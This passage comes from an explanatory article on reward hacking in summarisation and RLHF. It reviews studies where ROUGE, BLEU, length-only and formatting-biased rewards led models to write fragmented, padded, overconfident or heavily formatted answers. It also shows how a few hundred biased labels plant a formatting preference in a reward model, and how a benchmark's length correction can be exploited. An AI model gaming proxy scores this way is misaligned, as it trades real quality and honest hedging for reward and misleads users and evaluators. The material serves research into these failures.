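Only the first candidate is an acceptable summary, but it scores lowest on both measures because *judge*, *told* and *repay* don't match the reference's wording. The second is nonsense that uses the reference's words. The third is broken into fragments, but ROUGE normally ignores punctuation, so it gets a perfect score.

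Published scores usually combine recall with precision, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference. Including precision stops a model from scoring well by copying the whole article. It makes no difference here because all three candidates are as long as the reference.

### Training on ROUGE alone

Summarisation models usually learn to predict each word of a reference summary from the article and the summary's preceding words. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, give two reasons why this doesn't produce the highest ROUGE scores. First, the trained model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which it never did in training. Second, training treats one wording as correct, although an article has many good summaries. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because the model writes a whole summary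 and receives a score for it.

Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, their model wrote a summary $y^s$ by random sampling and a second one, $\hat{y}$, by always taking the likeliest next word. With $r$ as the ROUGE-L score, the loss was

$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\,\log \pi(y^s \mid x)$$

Lowering this loss makes the sampled summary more likely if it scores higher than the other one, and less likely if it scores lower.

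They trained on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, starting from a model that had already gone through ordinary training. Five crowdworkers then rated each model's summaries of 100 test articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote which summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language-model training | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
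| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, even though raters scored it by how well a summary captured the article's important parts, which word overlap is meant to measure.

The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix began well and then continued: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model with ordinary training scored 41.58. The reference contains the phrase "Lewis Hamilton has", so the fragment gets credit for three words in the right order, as the fragments did in the deposit example.

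The flaws in the summaries depended on which version of ROUGE was used as the reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

### Why the mixed objective helped

The third model in the table learned from both losses at once:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

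Here $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the ordinary language-model loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the words of the reference summary. Reference summaries rarely have a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has". Putting one there doesn't lower the ROUGE score, but $L_{\text{ml}}$ keeps moving probability away from it and towards words that could continue the sentence.

$L_{\text{ml}}$ has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, because $\gamma$ also corrects for a difference in size between the two losses. $L_{\text{rl}}$ multiplies the log-probabilities by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small and can be positive or negative. $L_{\text{ml}}$ applies in full at every step and always favours human-written text. Current training recipes usually use a KL penalty for a similar effect, but it keeps the policy close to the reference policy rather than to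 human writing.

The mixed objective improved fluency but didn't measure factual accuracy. In the Grand Prix example, the mixed model produced a readable summary that falsely claimed Jenson Button had been someone's team-mate for 11 races in Bahrain.

Mixing also doesn't always work. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, added a ROUGE-L reward to a different summarisation model. They describe all their runs as mixed, but give the weight only for their other rewards. Readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. To measure how much information the summaries carried, they removed names from sentences in the article and had a question-answering model try to recover them from the summary. ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, while the accuracy score for the answers fell from 14.91 to 13.64 and the model's confidence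 in the right answer fell from 40.12 to 37.90. ROUGE-2 also fell, from 17.78 to 16.30, so the gain did not carry over even to a metric closely related to the one used in training.

A reward weighted mostly toward the question-answering scores raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability almost unchanged, at 6.96. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes this as part of a wider move from overlap rewards to measures of meaning, which led to much less reward hacking. Researchers had first tried to repair overlap rewards with mixed losses and extra hand-written terms.

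### A rule that stopped predicting preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI measured how well ROUGE predicts human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, both before and after a model improves. Their supervised models had learned only to imitate summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Their human-feedback models were trained further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on labellers' comparisons.

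The table shows how often each method picked the summary that a labeller preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so differences in ability between models could not make the choice easier.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
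| 6.7B human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On summaries from the human-feedback model, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance. These pairs were probably harder to judge, since labellers also agreed less with one another. But the reward model and the crude rule of picking the longer summary both stayed well above chance.

The most likely explanation is that the better model makes fewer of the mistakes that ROUGE can detect. A summary that misses the point of a post tends to share few words with the reference. Suppose one summary misses the point in half the pairs, and ROUGE is right on 65% of those pairs and 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 57.5%. If the model stops missing the point, ROUGE's accuracy drops to 50%, although the scoring rule hasn't changed. The references had also become a poor standard, because labellers preferred the 6.7B human-feedback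 model's summaries to them about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

So a rule's accuracy depends on the texts it judges. Hauptvogel and colleagues' length rule, for example, did far better on MT-Bench than on HH-RLHF. This matters especially when a rule is used as a reward, because training changes the texts the model writes, and an accuracy measured before training may not hold for them.

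ROUGE showed the same weakness when it was used only to select summaries, without any training. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3B supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with the references. As the number of draws grew, the quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those selected by any of the learned reward models. ROUGE did badly even though it could compare every candidate with the reference, which the reward models never saw. Optimising hard enough against a learned reward model also lowers quality, and measurements later in the report show how the decline depends on the reward model's size.

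### Long answers in 2025

Today's models start from much more fluent text than the summarisers of 2017, and word overlap affects them differently. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write long answers to open-ended questions. They ran GRPO separately with four rewards:

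- ROUGE-L.
- BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference by the similarity of the numerical representations that a neural network gives their words in context.
- A general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which scores answers without a reference.
- PrefBERT, their own learned scorer with 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating, having trained on about 19,000 rated examples.

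Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing the models' names. GPT-4 separately rated answers to the full test set.

| Reward | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people | GPT-4 rating | Words per answer | Answers with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 37.8% | 3.59 | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 41.7% | 3.37 | 182 | 22% |
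| BERTScore | 3.23 | 41.5% | 3.49 | 180 | 24% |
| General reward model | 2.55 | 31.7% | 3.99 | 710 | 67% |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 51.0% | 3.98 | 258 | 81% |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward no longer produced broken sentences, but it helped little. People rated the trained model's answers slightly above the original model's, while GPT-4 rated them below. Li and colleagues found the answers generic and sometimes repetitive. When asked to sort AI technologies into categories, for example, the model tended to define each one instead. Repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. The same reward did more harm to a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose GPT-4 rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

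The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 over training. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so even tiny differences between them can change the policy. The more likely problem is that those differences had little to do with quality, since two good long answers can differ in most of their wording.

PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L looks small in the average rating and larger in the share of answers rated 4 or 5. The averages are hard to trust, however, because PrefBERT's ratings on the three datasets are 3.5 to 3.6, all above its reported overall rating of 3.36. That can't be right if the same ratings went into both. The raters had also developed PrefBERT, and the heavy use of headings and lists in its answers could have helped them recognize them.

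A learned scorer is not necessarily safer than word overlap. The general reward model rewarded length, and after 60 steps the policy was already writing up to the 1,024-token limit. People rated the trained policy well below the untrained model, but GPT-4 gave it the highest score of the five.

### When word overlap works

An overlap reward did much better in another experiment that year. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, an older score for machine translation. BLEU measures how many of an answer's phrases of one to four words appear in a reference, and penalises answers that are too short. On 889 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references from strong language models agreed with users' preferences 74.2% of the time. Two learned reward models reached about 77%, and picking the longer answer reached 65.1%.

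This is consistent with the 50% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE. The chatbot answers came from models of varying ability, so many pairs probably contained one plainly worse answer. The references were also strong. When the only reference came from a model with half a billion parameters, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, below that of the length rule.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. Across four benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain came from the overlap, not from GRPO alone. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5% of cases, and the second researcher did so in 52.5%.

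Much of the difference from Li and colleagues' result probably comes from the starting model. The 7-billion-parameter model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so imitating good references could teach it to answer the question in a sensible format. Li and colleagues started with a model that could already do this, and some of their references were casual Reddit answers that they describe as possibly poor or wrong.

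A good reference can also supply facts that a keyword list lacks. If the reference gives the correct deadline for returning a deposit, an answer with a false deadline misses that match, but one date has little effect on the score of a 200-word answer. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can be written in very different ways.

Chang and colleagues also trained the model on references from several different language models. References that agreed better with human preferences tended to produce better models, but the correlation was only 0.34, so a rule's accuracy on existing answers weakly predicted what a model would learn from it.

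## Training on length alone

Length is the easiest surface feature for a program to measure. Researchers had known for years that reinforcement learning on human preferences makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers, then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the experiment is an unusually clean test of a heuristic judge that ignores content.

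They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that could already follow instructions, and used three datasets:

- WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with labels from people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them from a prompt that asked for worse output, so nobody had to label them.

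For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the reward came from length

The average reward also rose. To separate better answers from longer ones, the researchers sorted all answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin:

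$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}_b^{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_b^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose the average reward is 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The overall average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero because the average reward at each length is unchanged.

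| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because few of the trained policy's WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones, so few bins held answers from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. Even then, length explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the token limit, so the policy could gain less by writing more.

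One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave a similar reason, added discomfort, fear of falling and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But the longer answers were sometimes better. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then spent a paragraph on the other options.

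### A reward that only counts tokens

For the second experiment, the researchers kept PPO and its KL penalty but replaced the reward model with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 tokens earns the maximum of 1, and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53.

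Twelve simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
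| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so on all three datasets the length-only formula is indistinguishable from the reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

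On WebGPT, the length-only policy reached its 56% win rate with only 18 extra tokens per answer, while picking the longest of eight samples added 41 tokens and brought no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat things, but the reference policy rarely does that, so the KL term penalizes repetition more than added descriptive detail. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation. On RLCD, the win rate fell from 64% to 51%, although the answers became much longer. The drop on WebGPT, from 56% to 53%, could be chance.

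This explanation is probably incomplete. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that here depends only on length. Among answers of the same length to the same prompt, it would therefore keep the reference policy's proportions, and so would picking the longest of eight samples. Neither method should produce better 120-token answers than the starting model does. The advantage could come from the lengths themselves, since the longest of eight samples is often a rambling outlier, while the formula mainly discourages very short answers. Or training a network to write longer answers may teach it a general habit of explaining more, which isn't the ideal solution but happens to help. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

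### Whether the simulated judge just likes long answers

One objection is that the simulated annotators may favor length, in which case a length reward would do well with them. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the longest-of-eight baseline partly addresses it. Longer answers alone didn't win on WebGPT or RLCD, but they won 57% of the time on Stack, as much as any trained policy within the margin of error, so the objection holds there.

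Judges of this type can be very sensitive to length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, because a detailed answer often contains more information.

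A simulated judge, not people, compared the answers in the length-only experiment, so the result shows only that a standard benchmark did not distinguish a learned reward model from a token counter. Either the policy learned little besides length from the reward model, or the benchmark failed to detect what else it learned. For WebGPT, the length bins favor the first explanation, since they use the reward model's own scores and don't involve the simulated judge.

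PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. The scores of a reward model trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and training on them did not make answers longer. The shortcut for this reward is instead a short refusal, which is often harmless.

### Repairs and their costs

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning:

- A length penalty adds $(1 - \text{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. An answer twice as long as the starting average loses one standard deviation.
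- A stronger KL penalty raises the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.
- Omission replaces any answer more than 24 tokens above the starting average with another from the same batch.
- Reward scaling subtracts the recent mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

The next table gives win rates against the policy trained with ordinary PPO, so anything below 50% is a loss. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

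| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100 tokens) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Omitting long answers | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |

On WebGPT, omission and reward scaling shortened the average answer by about 100 tokens and lowered the score by only one or two points, which is within the margin of error. Those tokens had raised the reward but had little effect on the judge's assessment. The other successful repairs lowered the score by four to nine points. Four of the six runs with a length penalty or omission failed outright, which suggests that the policy had relied heavily on length to raise its reward.

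The researchers also tried to repair the reward models. The chosen answer is longer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To balance the data, they discarded pairs until the longer answer was chosen half the time at each size of length gap. They also tried random pairing, which added pairs in which a rejected answer to the prompt is ranked above a good answer to a different prompt. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on new pairs, followed by the correlation between its reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

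| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the length bias on WebGPT but left the reward model barely better than chance. Having less data may account for part of the drop, but the drop also suggests that the original model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation with length. An analysis of training helps explain these results. For most pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly the same score. When it confidently preferred one answer, rightly or wrongly, that answer was usually the longer one. The model seems to learn to reward length from a small set of easy pairs and to learn little from the rest.

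Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% against ordinary PPO, even though the reward model's accuracy had fallen by eight points. Again, accuracy on existing answers was a poor guide to what a policy would learn. Random pairing also won 58% on Stack but only 44% on RLCD, and no repair worked on all three datasets.

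### Correcting DPO and the benchmark

DPO has no separate reward from which a developer could subtract a length penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO needs such a penalty just as much as methods with a separate reward. In HH-RLHF, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on this data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. Training can therefore greatly exaggerate a preference for length even when a length rule predicts the HH-RLHF labels only slightly better than chance.

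Their remedy starts from a reward with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token and repeats the derivation of DPO. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term is positive, so the loss is already low and the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, and counting words instead of tokens, the deposit pair B over A starts with a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.50. A pair in which the chosen answer is 130 words shorter would start at 0.79. The pair B over C, whose lengths are closer, keeps a weight of 0.35 and still trains the policy towards the false deadline.

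At the same $\beta$, the length term made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate, as judged by GPT-4. A strong KL penalty can also keep answers short, but it limits everything else the policy could learn. The benefit of the length term is clearer when the two methods are compared at equal answer lengths. The length-regularised models then had win rates almost 20 points higher on HH-RLHF and almost 15 points higher on Reddit summaries. Park and colleagues tested only one model size, and smaller models seem to rely on length more than larger ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a later variant made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

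Dubois and colleagues corrected for length in the benchmark instead of in training. Their method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the competing answer, and how difficult the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise instructions to 51.6% with the detailed ones. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

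The correction created a new loophole. If a developer cuts all answers except the likely winners to a few characters, the regression attributes the losses to length. This raised one model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and limiting the size of the length term brought it down to 12.2%. The correction can also undervalue an answer that won because its extra length added useful information.

### Newer ways to remove the bias

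A fixed penalty per token assumes that every token adds the same amount to the reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, sometimes falling slightly. A single penalty would therefore be too weak for short answers or too harsh for long ones. They then alternated between refitting the curve and retraining the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores as uncorrelated with the curve as possible.

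After correction, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the rejected answer was longer. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, so reporting only that figure, as is usual, would not have shown the change. A policy trained by DPO on the corrected model's labels wrote 174 tokens on average instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

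In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing only an answer's length would change its reward. Nobody can test this directly, because it is very hard to shorten an answer without changing anything else. Their method uses a weaker condition. It sorts answers into length bins and penalises the reward model if the distribution of rewards differs between bins. Policies trained this way generally did better than ones trained with an ordinary length penalty. But if longer answers in the data really are better on average, equal rewards across bins would erase a true difference. A second version applies the condition separately to chosen and rejected answers, so the two groups can keep different rewards.

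### What a length penalty can encourage

A length penalty lowers the score for useful words and padding equally. Suppose the deposit rule subtracted 0.005 points per word. Answer B, with 220 words, would drop from 1.00 to −0.10. A one-word heading above a list of the six bare keywords would score 0.765, so the best strategy would be to keep the keywords and cut all the advice.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a subtler version of this problem in a real model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a learned reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy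 did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither factual accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because caveats take up tokens, so a model pushed to be brief drops them and sounds more certain.

Tests of the reward model alone can miss such effects, because they use a fixed set of answers and training produces different ones. Park and colleagues had already seen this in DPO, where the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers from the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can determine how training will turn out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and identical test scores, but different starting policies. After training, one case is a clean success, one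 improves quality but adds a new bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one and loses quality, and one overcorrects.

They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of those four the new correlation was stronger than the original. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), applying a correction outside the data it was built on raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441.

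Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough evidence to show it removed a bias without creating another. They recommend training a policy with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

### When longer answers are better

All these fixes treat length as a bias, but a full explanation needs more words than a vague one, and many people want the full explanation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked a chatbot for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they rated responses.

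The right length can depend on whether people read or hear the answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same responses as text and as audio. When the prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes, readers preferred a response with three facts to a response with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

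Researchers can vary information and padding separately to tell their effects apart. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did this with prompts that asked either for trivia and digressions or for relevant depth. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. In the other 25, one answer was complete and the other was cut off. The padding score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

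| Judge | Padding score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut-off pairs. A program that always picks the longer answer would score 100%, so this result means little without the padding score. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded completeness without rewarding padding, while the Llama and Gemini judges rewarded both.

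For a reward used in training, Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing the effect of length in steps, from none to all, and measuring the quality of the policy trained at each step. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one lowers it, the full correction went too far. If even partial corrections don't help, length was probably carrying real information. Quality has to be measured independently of the reward, because a judge that uses the same criteria would only reproduce the proxy score.

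## Lists and bold type from a small share of biased labels

A judge that ignores length can still reward headings, lists and bold type. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly existing judges favour such formatting. They then used a few hundred labels to plant a similar preference in a reward model and traced it into the policies trained with that model. They first posted the work in 2024, so its judges and models are several generations old.

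### Removing one feature at a time

Formatted answers win more often in ordinary preference data. In votes from Chatbot Arena users, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of the losing ones. In data from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These counts can't show that bold type caused those answers to win, because a stronger model may write better answers and also use more bold.

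To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven open models, kept those that contained a given pattern, and removed only that pattern. A judge then compared the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern and counted a tie as half a win, so the version with the pattern would win 50% of the time if the judge had no preference. Chance can move that figure by about 7 points either way. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won.

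| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists is probably too high. The paper's appendix gives 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which comes to 71% if each tie counts as half a win. The list made no difference to GPT-4 Turbo's verdict in more than half the pairs, but when it picked a winner, it picked the response with the list 95% of the time.

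OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases, including a bias towards length. Its preference for bold type fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, similar to how some corrections for length bias create a new one.

Formatting can also reverse a judge's preference between two different answers. One prompt asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one. The paper gives only two examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

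### Newer judges and human readers

Soumik ran a similar test on five judges between April and June 2025. Each judge compared 50 answers in markdown, the plain-text marks for headings, lists and bold type, with plain-prose versions of the same answers, and saw every pair in both orders. The markdown versions' scores, converted to the scale above, were 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84% with Claude Sonnet 4, 70% with Llama 3.3 70B and 55% with GPT-4o.

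The preference depended heavily on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions. For creative writing, it had no overall preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the bias, but Claude Sonnet 4 still chose markdown about 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 80%. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, and they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict.

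There is less evidence about the judges of late 2026. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others for nine biases. These judges rarely changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. But the nine biases did not include formatting, so the study doesn't show whether judges still favour it.

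Some of the preference for lists and bold type comes from people. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French site for comparing chatbots. After adjusting for the model and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19.0% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. For lists, the increase in odds was 6.6%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data behind several reward models and found that when only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. In controlled pairs, reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features in the study. The models' preference for lists therefore partly matches human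 preference, but models seem to apply it more uniformly than people do.

### Planting a bias with a few hundred labels

To see how such a preference arises, Zhang and colleagues built a base set of 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback answers whose scores differed by more than one point. They deleted the examples that contained the pattern under study, then added pairs that differed only in that pattern, always labelling the formatted version as chosen. They trained a reward model, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the mixture for a single pass. Each result in the table comes from a reward model trained with only one type of added pair.

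| Added pairs | Approximate number | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

The numbers of pairs are calculated on the assumption that the percentages refer to all 71,600. If the percentages refer to what remained after the deletions, the numbers are even smaller.

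About a hundred labels produced most of the preference for lists, and using ten times as many raised it by only 8 points. The preference for bold type took more labels to develop but ended higher. When the researchers planted both patterns in one model, they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because bold would otherwise have dominated. That model preferred bold 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0%.

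### Why so few labels are enough

Like the length rule's errors, the planted labels don't average out, because they are all biased in the same direction. The two responses in each planted pair also differ in only one respect, so the reward model can lower its loss only by scoring the list higher.

A simple model makes this precise. Let the reward be

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c\,f(y)$$

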